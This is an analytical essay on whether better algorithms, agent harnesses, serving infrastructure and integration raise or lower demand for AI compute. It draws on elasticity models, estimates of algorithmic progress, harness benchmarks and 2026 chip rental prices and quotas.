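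Tadepalli models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. If AI writes code for experiments faster than researchers can decide what to test, a more efficient coding model mostly reduces the number of chips needed. Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. With this value, the model's equations imply that an efficiency gain raises the value of a chip used for automated research only if a 1% increase in effective compute would raise research output by more than 0.39%. This result assumes that the research staff and the set of tasks AI can do stay fixed, and that each extra unit of research is worth the same.

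As AI takes over more research tasks, compute contributes more to the work and the condition becomes easier to meet. A laboratory may therefore want fewer chips after a pure efficiency gain, but many more after its models learn to choose experiments as well as run them. The threshold is uncertain because, according to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated this elasticity directly. Tadepalli uses a range from 0 to 0.83, so the required response runs from 1% down to 0.17%.

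The essay also notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Epoch AI thinks this directly contradicts the view that better algorithms reduce spending. More recent figures look similar. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

These figures rule out the prediction that better algorithms would stop the growth in spending, but they cannot show that better algorithms caused it. Spending could have grown because investors became more optimistic or because larger models could do new things, and it might have grown faster if algorithms had not improved. Estimating e requires separating the response to efficiency from everything else that increased demand during the same years.

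### Saturation and the rebound in energy

Energy economists have been trying to make this separation for longer than anyone in AI. Epoch AI reports that most empirical studies of modern energy markets find no Jevons paradox, since the rebound in use is too weak to cancel the saving and greater efficiency reduces total energy use. The effect varies by market. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while cars with better fuel economy have mostly saved their owners money.

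Data centres offer a closer parallel. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, report that the world's data centres did 550% more computation in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity, so each unit of electricity did about six times as much work. Applying the formula to electricity instead of compute gives an elasticity of about 1.03, assuming only efficiency changed. But cloud services, social media and streaming video also added demand in those years, so the response to efficiency alone was probably below 1. The estimate is rough because electricity is only one of the costs of computing.

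Wiesner and colleagues do not expect that balance to last. A Jevons-style rebound requires both an efficiency gain and elastic demand, and they argue that demand for most earlier kinds of computing was eventually limited by markets or human attention. For example, a person can watch at most 24 hours of video a day. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, can use extra compute to search longer, check their work or generate their own training data, so they see no natural saturation point for this demand. They think even a thousandfold improvement in software would probably go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

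The lack of a saturation point does not establish this. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value, value keeps rising, but e is exactly 1 and efficiency gains leave purchases unchanged. Wiesner and colleagues describe the gains from reasoning as requiring exponential investments in compute, which roughly matches that curve. Users will put all the savings back into compute only if the value of an answer grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the compute behind it. That may be true of a proof or a drug design but not of a weather summary.

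### Agents that use more tokens when tokens get cheaper

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, give a more specific reason why demand might be elastic. They argue that firms building services on AI models redesign those services when tokens get cheaper. A firm that used to send one question to a model and show the answer may switch to an agent that plans, calls other programs and checks its own work, which takes many more tokens. They call this a "structural Jevons paradox" because it comes from changes in how firms use AI and would occur even without new customers.

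In the model, each firm chooses a level of complexity, d. Its productivity rises with complexity as

h(d) = 1 + φ d^ν,

where ν is between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. Each unit of output takes

τ(d) = 1 + ξd

times as many tokens as it would with the simplest design. The firm adds complexity until the extra output is worth no more than the extra tokens. A fall in the token price thus raises the demand for tokens in two ways, because firms produce more and because each unit of output uses more tokens. Total spending on tokens increases if the two responses add up to more than 1% for each 1% cut in price.

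Zhang and Zhang set a complexity of 5 to mean ten times the tokens of a simple prompt, which implies that ξ is 1.8. At that level, 1% more complexity takes 0.9% more tokens. Suppose a 1% price cut raises output by 0.5% and complexity by 0.8%. Token use then rises by 0.5% plus 0.9 × 0.8%, or 1.22%, which is more than the price fell, so spending rises. A firm with a complexity of 0.5 needs only about 0.47% more tokens for each 1% of added complexity. With the same responses, its token use rises by 0.88%, so its spending falls. On these numbers, the paradox depends on elaborate agents already being common.

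Zhang and Zhang prove that spending rises if firms adjust their designs strongly enough. They do not prove that firms do this, and rely instead on a simulation in which the token price suddenly halves. The simulated firms increase reasoning depth by 45%, memory by 38% and tool use by 25%. Zhang and Zhang report an elasticity of 1.42 and conclude that the industry's revenue rises.

Whether a price cut raises revenue depends on how the elasticity is calculated. The paper defines it as the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of 1.42, a 50% price cut would then raise token use by 71%, and revenue would fall by about 14% (0.5 × 1.71 ≈ 0.86). If 1.42 is instead the exponent of a constant-elasticity demand curve, token use would rise to about 2.7 times its old level and revenue would rise by about a third. If the price halved because each token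 took half the compute, total compute would likewise fall by about 14% under the first definition and rise by about a third under the second.

On the second reading, it is hard to attribute most of the increase to new designs. If no part of complexity rises by more than 45%, the formula for τ implies that tokens per unit of output rise by at most 45%. To reach 2.7 times the tokens, firms would have to produce at least 1.8 times as much output. More than half of the growth would then come from the old kind of expansion, through more customers or more work for each. The simulation may use a steeper token formula than the one in the text, but the paper does not give one. Its parameter table uses ξ only for a different quantity, with a value of 0.2.

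Firms have to sell that extra output. Each firm in the model chooses its design as though the price of its product were fixed, although elsewhere the paper gives each firm a downward-sloping demand curve. If every firm doubled its output of legal summaries, their price would fall, and so would the benefit of a more complex agent. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their model is a partial equilibrium one and assumes elastic supplies of labour and energy. Their mechanism is plausible, and anyone who has replaced a chatbot with an agent has seen it on a small scale, but the figure of 1.42 is a simulation result, not a measurement.

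### How fast algorithms improve

The elasticity determines whether better algorithms raise or lower the demand for compute, and the growth of A determines the size of the change. Estimates of that growth range from less than 10% to a factor of about 60 per year, largely because researchers measure different things.

Algorithmic efficiency is commonly estimated to improve threefold or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a little under a threefold improvement a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold, but for running models rather than training them. It found that the price of reaching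 a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, and it reached the threefold figure by restricting the data to open models, to limit the effects of competition, and allowing for cheaper hardware. Training and inference could easily have improved at different speeds, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the literature, puts the gain from pretraining progress alone at a factor of several each year.

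Ho and colleagues arrived at a higher central figure, six times a year, by using their capability scale. They assumed that a model's score is

score = k log F + b,

where F is the compute used to train it, k (unrelated to the k of the demand formula) is what extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. This let them work out b for other models, and they found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. With an average k of 0.168, that is worth a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, in training compute (here e is the mathematical constant).

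Much of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families imply gains of about five and four times a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twenty, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. The trend in b is also uncertain. With the Llama 2 value of k alone, the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 10, and across all three families it could be as high as 50. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to nine. They also assumed that progress was equally fast at every scale, but the comparison between transformers and LSTMs casts doubt on that.

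The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The post estimates how fast the minimum training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score has fallen since 2023. The average across score levels, using weights the post describes as subjective, was a factor of about 60 a year, and the median was 16. As a check, the post compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute.

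This method deliberately counts distillation and training on the output of other models, whereas Ho and colleagues left distilled models out. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. A few models can strongly affect the result. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute for what they achieved, the weighted figure drops from 57 to 44, though the median stays at 16. The post's overall estimate is about 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

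At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* looked at public contests to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. With the data and model size fixed, algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Tadepalli reports an even lower figure, from researchers who retrained old designs with and without each innovation. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 over eleven years is about 9% a year.

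Tadepalli combined this last figure with three others, for inference, pretraining and image recognition, giving inference half the total weight. The result was about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

| Source | What improved | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, on retrained old designs | Pretraining, without gains that depend on scale | 1.09 |
| Gundlach | Training a small model of fixed size on fixed data | 1.6 |
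| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models at a given benchmark score | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training the most capable models | 6 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a score that others have reached | 16 or 60 |

MIRI's figures help in judging how soon a smaller company or a poorer country could train a model like today's best, which is the access effect. A leading laboratory has nobody to catch up with, so a factor of 60 does not belong in its demand formula. Tadepalli's average and the estimate by Ho and colleagues are closer to what such a laboratory faces. With an elasticity of 2, a 2.5-fold gain over a year raises willingness to pay for a fixed quantity of compute by 58%, and a sixfold gain raises it by 145%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same gains lower it by 60% and 83%.

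The rate might also change under a cap. If most past gains depended on training runs getting larger, developers confined to one scale would gain much less from the same ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that model, capabilities eventually stop growing once compute does, and further ideas then add nothing to what a developer would pay for a chip.

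The paper also suggests an explanation that is more hopeful for researchers with a fixed amount of compute. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

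## How harnesses and serving infrastructure change the value of compute

felipecalerof expects companies to pay more for compute as harnesses and deployment infrastructure improve, and mentions the two together as if they were one development. They affect demand in different ways. Both also differ from the integration of AI into a firm's own systems, which often arrives at the same time.

Suppose a company wants AI to handle its invoices. A better harness lets the model open files, check its arithmetic and try again after an error, so it finishes more of the invoices it starts. Better serving infrastructure produces the same tokens in fewer chip-hours, so each token costs less. Integration with the company's orders and payment system lets the model match invoices to orders and pay them, which it could not do before.

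Better serving acts like an increase in the efficiency A in the previous section's formula, so it raises the demand for compute only if demand for the work is elastic enough. Integration increases the number of tasks buyers want done at every price, which stretches the demand curve to the right. A harness's effect is harder to predict because it usually changes both the success rate and the compute used per task.

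### One task worth $50

Suppose a finished task is worth $50 to the buyer and compute costs $5 a unit. A bare model uses one unit and succeeds 40% of the time. With a harness, the model uses three units, because it also plans and checks its work, and it succeeds 70% of the time.

| | Bare model | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per task | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Value per unit if failure costs nothing | $20 | $11.70 |
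| Left per task after paying for compute | $15 | $20 |
| Value per unit if each failure costs $30 | $2 | $8.67 |
| Left per task after paying for compute | a loss of $3 | $11 |

If failure costs nothing, the harness lowers the average value of a unit of compute by over 40%. The buyer still prefers it because it leaves them $5 more per task, so their compute use triples. The two extra units bring in $15 together and are worth buying at up to $7.50 each.

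A firm with 1,000 such tasks a day would buy 1,000 units without the harness, at any price up to $20. With the harness, it would buy 3,000 units at prices up to $7.50, and 1,000 at prices between $7.50 and $20. Demand at the current price therefore triples, but the firm would still pay no more than $20 for any unit. If a shortage or a cap pushed the price to $8, the firm would stop using the harness and go back to buying 1,000 units.

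Now suppose each failure costs $30, perhaps because someone has to trace and reverse a wrong payment. The bare model is worth 0.4 × $50 − 0.6 × $30 = $2 a task, which is less than its compute costs, so the firm buys nothing. With the harness, the model is worth 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $30 = $26 a task, or $8.67 a unit. The harness therefore creates a market where there was none, and raises willingness to pay as well as use.

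With these success rates, the harness raises the value of a unit only if a failure costs more than about $16.70. felipecalerof's premise therefore fits work where mistakes are expensive better than work like drafting an email, where the user can throw away a bad attempt.

A buyer who can spot failures for free can instead run the bare model again. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, up to three attempts would finish 78% of tasks, using slightly less than two units of compute per task on average, and nobody would want the harness. But models tend to fail at the same tasks each time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran coding agents on 45 hard tasks without changing anything. If all tasks had been equally uncertain, about a quarter to a half of the outcomes would have changed between runs, given the agents' pass rates. The median share that changed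 was 13%.

### The same model in different harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared one model's results in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

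GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, for $26,098, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, for $18,817. These runs used different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9%, the model scored only 54.8% in the Standard harness, for $40,705, so the gaps in score and cost are both larger when the setting is the same. ARC Prize doesn't give the cost per game, but it reports that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and setting that both harnesses solved.

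This harness raised the score and reduced the bill, unlike the one in the $50 example. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why that can happen, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

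OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, although ARC Prize's own tests of Astra agree with its result. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already used the two settings, so the result shows how much a model loses in a harness with a poor memory. It is weaker evidence that next year's harnesses will add as much to products that already have a good harness.

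Memory also explains the gains in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026). Lewis limited a coding model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time and changed the harness so that it shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks. The window was small by current standards, since requests in one benchmark of coding agents average about 27,000 tokens, according to Nvidia.

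Harnesses that programmers already use differ much less in what they get done. Liu and Han tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its history. No harness was consistently best. Averaged across four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on 445 tasks. On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the original harness.

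There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A firm can therefore gain by matching the harness to the model, but it may need a different harness for each model.

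Two other studies also suggest that the choice of harness makes little difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 coding tasks and found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used private tasks to test whether models perform better in their developers' own harnesses than in a neutral one. The average difference was about one point for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but in opposite directions, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a gap of several points.

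The evidence is thinner outside coding. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's average score on retail customer-service tasks by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test had only 15 tasks, and no model's difference between its best and worst harness was statistically significant.

The advantage of an elaborate harness may also be shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks in the simpler mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its maker's harness. The figures were 64.9% and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 74.2% and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. These results come from different testers, and high scores have less room to rise, but the narrowing gap would also make sense if newer models can do some of what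 a harness used to do for them. Liu and Han also cite a study that tested 35 successive releases of one harness with the model fixed. Performance did not improve significantly across the releases, while token use nearly doubled.

All these coding studies compare one working harness with another. Without a harness, a model cannot open files or run tests, so it would fix almost nothing in a real software project. The first usable harness probably created a market, as in the second half of the $50 example, and that gain has already happened in coding.

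### Many more tokens for the same work

Harnesses differ far more in what they consume than in how many tasks they solve. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the same Qwen model on 50 tasks in two harnesses, Goose and OpenCode. The model solved 48% in Goose, using about 28,000 tokens per solved task, and 50% in OpenCode, using about 1.15 million. It took a similar number of turns in both, 18 and 22 on average, so most of the gap probably comes from how much text each turn carried. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) recorded a 139-fold difference for one model on a single software task.

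These ratios overstate the difference in compute. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, but the serving system can store that history in processed form and reuse it with little new computation. Liu and Han used prices that include the discount for this cached text. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. With that model, GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, even though OpenCode was the wasteful harness in Vats and Golev's test.

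A firm that switched from the expensive harness to the cheap one would pay about a third as much per solved task. This efficiency gain has the same uncertain effect on demand as a better algorithm. Better harnesses can therefore mean less compute, and the evidence from coding gives little reason to expect that they generally mean more.

### How a rack of chips serves its users

Better serving infrastructure delivers the same answers at a lower cost, but the size of the saving depends on what users ask for. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models serving for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In the basic case, a user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

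The first stage is prefill. The rack processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel and caches the results so that it does not have to reprocess the input for each new token. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic and takes about 1 millisecond of the rack's time per user.

The second stage is decode, in which the rack produces the answer one token at a time. For every token, it reads the model's weights, about 500 gigabytes, and each user's cache from memory. Reading the weights 1,000 times takes about 868 milliseconds, however many users share the rack, and reading each user's cache adds half a millisecond. The arithmetic takes another half a millisecond per user, so the chips spend most of this stage waiting for memory.

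Batching spreads the cost of reading the weights across many users. Chunked prefill goes further by using the idle arithmetic capacity during decode to start on the next group's prefill. A batch of B users then takes as long as the slower of the two jobs, arithmetic or memory traffic:

time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

With 100 users, memory is the bottleneck and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. At about 870 users the two times are equal, and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users after that only makes each of them wait longer. Without chunked prefill, the same 870 users would get about 400,000 tokens a second between them. (The essay gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds in one place and uses 0.5 in this calculation. With 0.3, the balance point would be nearer 1,090 users.)

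Speculative decoding is another way to reduce the time spent reading weights. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so every correct guess saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size. The whole process speeds up by 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique doesn't speed up prefill, and it stops helping once arithmetic is the bottleneck.

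Real systems fall short of these figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and concluded that chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. With those speeds, a fuller calculation that includes speculative decoding lowers the estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Scaling that estimate up to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 gives the world totals in the second column below. The other two columns are calculated from those totals.

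| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens a second, all chips | Output tokens per chip-hour | Tokens in and out a second, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 21 million | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 6.4 million | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 0.5 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold as requests lengthen, in large part because the chips process sixteen times as much input for every 1,000 tokens they produce. The total number of tokens they handle falls less than threefold. The rest of the drop in output comes mostly from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. Doubling the input doubles both the number of tokens and the number of others each one is related to, so this work quadruples. The most useful batch size also shrinks, from about 870 users to 130 when the input grows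 from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens.

Agents are the main users of long requests. For a chip-hour to earn as much from the longest requests as from the shortest, each output token has to be worth 40 times as much. A token used to repair a payment system may be worth that much more than one in a chatty summary. Still, a harness that fills the conversation with old material makes shared chips less productive, so condensing that material frees capacity for other users. Epoch AI's model somewhat overstates the loss from long requests because it treats each request as new, while a real agent can reuse most of its cache from one step to the next.

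### How much serving has improved

Some software gains are much larger than Epoch AI's estimate for speculative decoding. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a version of that technique cut the cost of output on GB300 chips from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. The benchmark required 150 tokens a second for every user, while Epoch AI assumes a minimum of 35. At the higher speed, a system without speculative decoding can probably serve only a few users each time it reads the weights, so adding the technique saves far more.

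SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe another gain from software alone. TileRT, an engine that prepares the whole decode process in advance as a single program, reached up to 500 tokens a second per user on one server of B200 chips, about three times as fast as newer GB300 racks with conventional software. At the same cost per token, however, the advantage was at most twofold, and it would be smaller for users who accept slower answers.

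Chips have improved as well. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew faster than its compute. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the finding, explains that the underlying index does not account for software maturity. The faster growth therefore comes from hardware with more memory, faster links between chips and better support for low-precision arithmetic. The index is based on a conversation with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. By this measure, a GB300 does the work of eight previous-generation H200s, though its advantage in peak arithmetic is far smaller.

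The same article reports that a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput in a test with a real model, Kimi K3. Epoch AI also expects slower growth, because the next generation should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, not eight. A limit counted in arithmetic operations would not restrict these gains, since a firm could switch to chips that serve more users per operation and stay under the limit.

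In the $50 task, better serving can lower or raise the firm's compute use, depending on whether the firm already uses the harness. Suppose serving improves so that one unit of compute does twice the work, and failure costs nothing. The harness now needs 1.5 units instead of 3. At $5 a unit, the firm already used the harness, so its compute per task falls by half. At $10 a unit, the harness had been too expensive, so the firm used the bare model, with one unit per task. It now switches to the harness and buys 1.5 units. This switch is a small example of the mechanism that Zhang and Zhang describe, in which cheaper tokens lead firms to adopt more elaborate agents.

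### Connecting models to a firm's work

Integration affects demand more predictably. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day that AI can do, with values spread evenly from nothing to $20. Each task needs one unit of compute, so at $5 a unit the firm buys 750 units a day. It then connects the model to its customer records and finds another 2,000 daily tasks with the same spread of values. At $5, it now buys 2,250 units. If it could get only 750, it would use them on the most valuable quarter of its 3,000 tasks, and the last unit would be worth $15 to it instead of $5.

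So integration raises both use and willingness to pay, regardless of the cost of failure or the elasticity of demand. This effect is the strongest support for felipecalerof's claim about deployment, if "deployment infrastructure" includes integration.

Direct measurements are scarce. Liu and Han mention a benchmark study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. This was only a benchmark, but a similar loss could occur at a firm whose files are not in a form its agent can read. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outsiders pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Their agents are presumably well connected to their code and experiments, but the researchers also get new models early and may not pay for what they use, so the growth cannot all be attributed to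 integration.

Access to a firm's systems does not help with tasks the model cannot do well. In a November 2026 test included in Epoch AI's *Publications*, six models, among them GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, attempted real work from Epoch AI itself. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A firm might still buy such work as a first draft, at a lower price per unit than finished work.

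Better models may also replace some of the integration that firms have paid for. Zhang and Zhang use the term "orchestration capital" for a firm's own connecting software, prompt collections and specialist knowledge, and warn of a "Wrapper Trap" in which more capable general models make that investment worthless. This would hurt companies that sell such software more than it would hurt demand for chips. If a general model can work out how a firm's accounts department operates, the firm needs less connecting software, but it still needs compute to run the model.

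Much of the work of integrating AI requires no new model. Firms have to clean up records, grant permissions and decide who answers for mistakes, which can take years. They could continue this work with existing models under a restriction on training, so demand for inference could keep growing even if algorithms stopped improving.

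## What the compute market shows

Chip prices can rise because buyers value chips more or because factories are having trouble, so the quantity sold matters too. In the lorry market, firms hired 300 lorries a day at £300 each. If they later hire 400 at £320, willingness to pay must have risen, because on the old demand curve the 400th lorry was worth only £200. Scarce tyres might explain part of the higher price, but alone they would have reduced the number of hires.

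In 2026 both the price and the quantity of compute rose, so buyers were willing to pay more for a given amount of it, as felipecalerof expected. The reason is much harder to establish. Better algorithms and harnesses are one explanation, but models also improved, investors lent freely and memory chips ran short.

### Rents on old chips

The most informative price is the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia has since released an improved version, the H200, and a new generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Competition from newer chips should therefore lower the H100's rent by roughly a fifth in ten months.

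The rent fell as expected until late 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By March 2026 they had climbed to $2.35, and chips available without a contract had sold out. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports a similar rise in an index from the company Silicon Data. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its list prices in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

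The latest price figures come from an October blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used prices from the data company Ornn. Two news reports of that post disagree on how much prices had risen since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143%.

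The blog post also compared rents with what they would have been if chips had lost value evenly over six years, and one of the reports may have mixed up the two comparisons. The reports agree that rents rose for every chip model and rose most for the H200.

| H100 rent per hour | Start | End | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | 38% |
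| Silicon Data index | just under $2, January 2026 | close to $3, early August 2026 | about 50% |
| Ornn index | January 2026 | October 2026 | 35% or 54% |
| Nebius list price, no contract | $3.85, September 2026 | $4.50, October 2026 | 17% |

Changes within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because each index draws on different sellers and contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, for example, describes an index that blends spot prices (for immediate rental) with surveys of contract prices.

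The indexes also differ on timing. In Ornn's data, spot rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis' contract prices rose. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* dates the recovery to April and May. But *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reported that Ornn's Blackwell price had already risen 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08.

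Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, that would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100's worth of compute. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

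In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming that their chips would last too long. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, a Taiwanese news article, treats the higher rents for old chips as support for the companies' side. The rents do support it for now, but a chip that earns well during a shortage may earn little once the shortage ends.

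When the B200 came to market in September 2025, it rented for more than the H200. According to the investor Tunguz, new supply cut the gap to $0.28 an hour by November, before the shortage began. The gap widened to $1.80 after February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Quotas, outages and flat fees

Rents don't capture all the unmet demand, because AI companies often rationed access instead of raising prices. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, raising prices is risky for companies competing fiercely for users. Anthropic metered use at peak hours, and PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* reports that the company also temporarily doubled its limits at quieter times. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products.

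Tools for programmers were under similar pressure. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports daily and weekly quotas at Windsurf, a coding tool, in March and new limits on GitHub's Copilot in April. It also reports that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means about 23 hours of outage. The 99.99% availability usual at established cloud providers would allow 13 minutes over the same period.

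Customers who hit a quota would have used more at the going price, so prices in early 2026 understated what some buyers would pay. Subscribers' token use can overstate it, because under a flat monthly fee extra tokens cost them nothing, and they may use them on tasks worth less than the compute. A surge in that use is therefore weak evidence of willingness to pay.

Companies have been reducing this distortion. In April, OpenAI began charging business users of its coding agent Codex by the token instead of by the message. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic blocked outside programs disguised as its own software to use flat-rate subscriptions.

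The better evidence comes from customers who pay for each token. Use of OpenAI's programming interface, where most customers are businesses, rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. At that pace, use would grow about sixfold in a year.

### Tokens grew faster than chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned of a compute crunch because demand for tokens appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and the world's capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold. It based the tenfold figure on the number of tokens Google processed and on the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers.

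Both are counts of tokens that companies served, so there must have been chips to serve them. *The Price of Progress* estimated that running open models becomes about three times as efficient each year. If capacity grows 3.4-fold and each unit of it does three times the work, companies can serve about ten times as many tokens without a shortage. Epoch AI wanted to know how demand would grow at a fixed price and model size, but its proxies don't measure this because prices and models both changed. Epoch AI calls the proxies imperfect for similar reasons.

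Traffic is also surprisingly low. Exponential View estimates it at about 5 billion tokens a second. The world's Blackwell chips could handle 180 billion input and output tokens a second if requests were short, according to Epoch AI's model, so current traffic would use about 3% of their capacity. If requests were very long, it would use about 8%.

So token counts cannot explain why AI companies ran short of chips. One reason is that they use much of their compute for research and training. Epoch AI also guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, the model behind those capacity figures, so each GPT-5.5 token would take more compute. Customers also tend to want tokens at the same time of day, as Anthropic's off-peak offers indicate.

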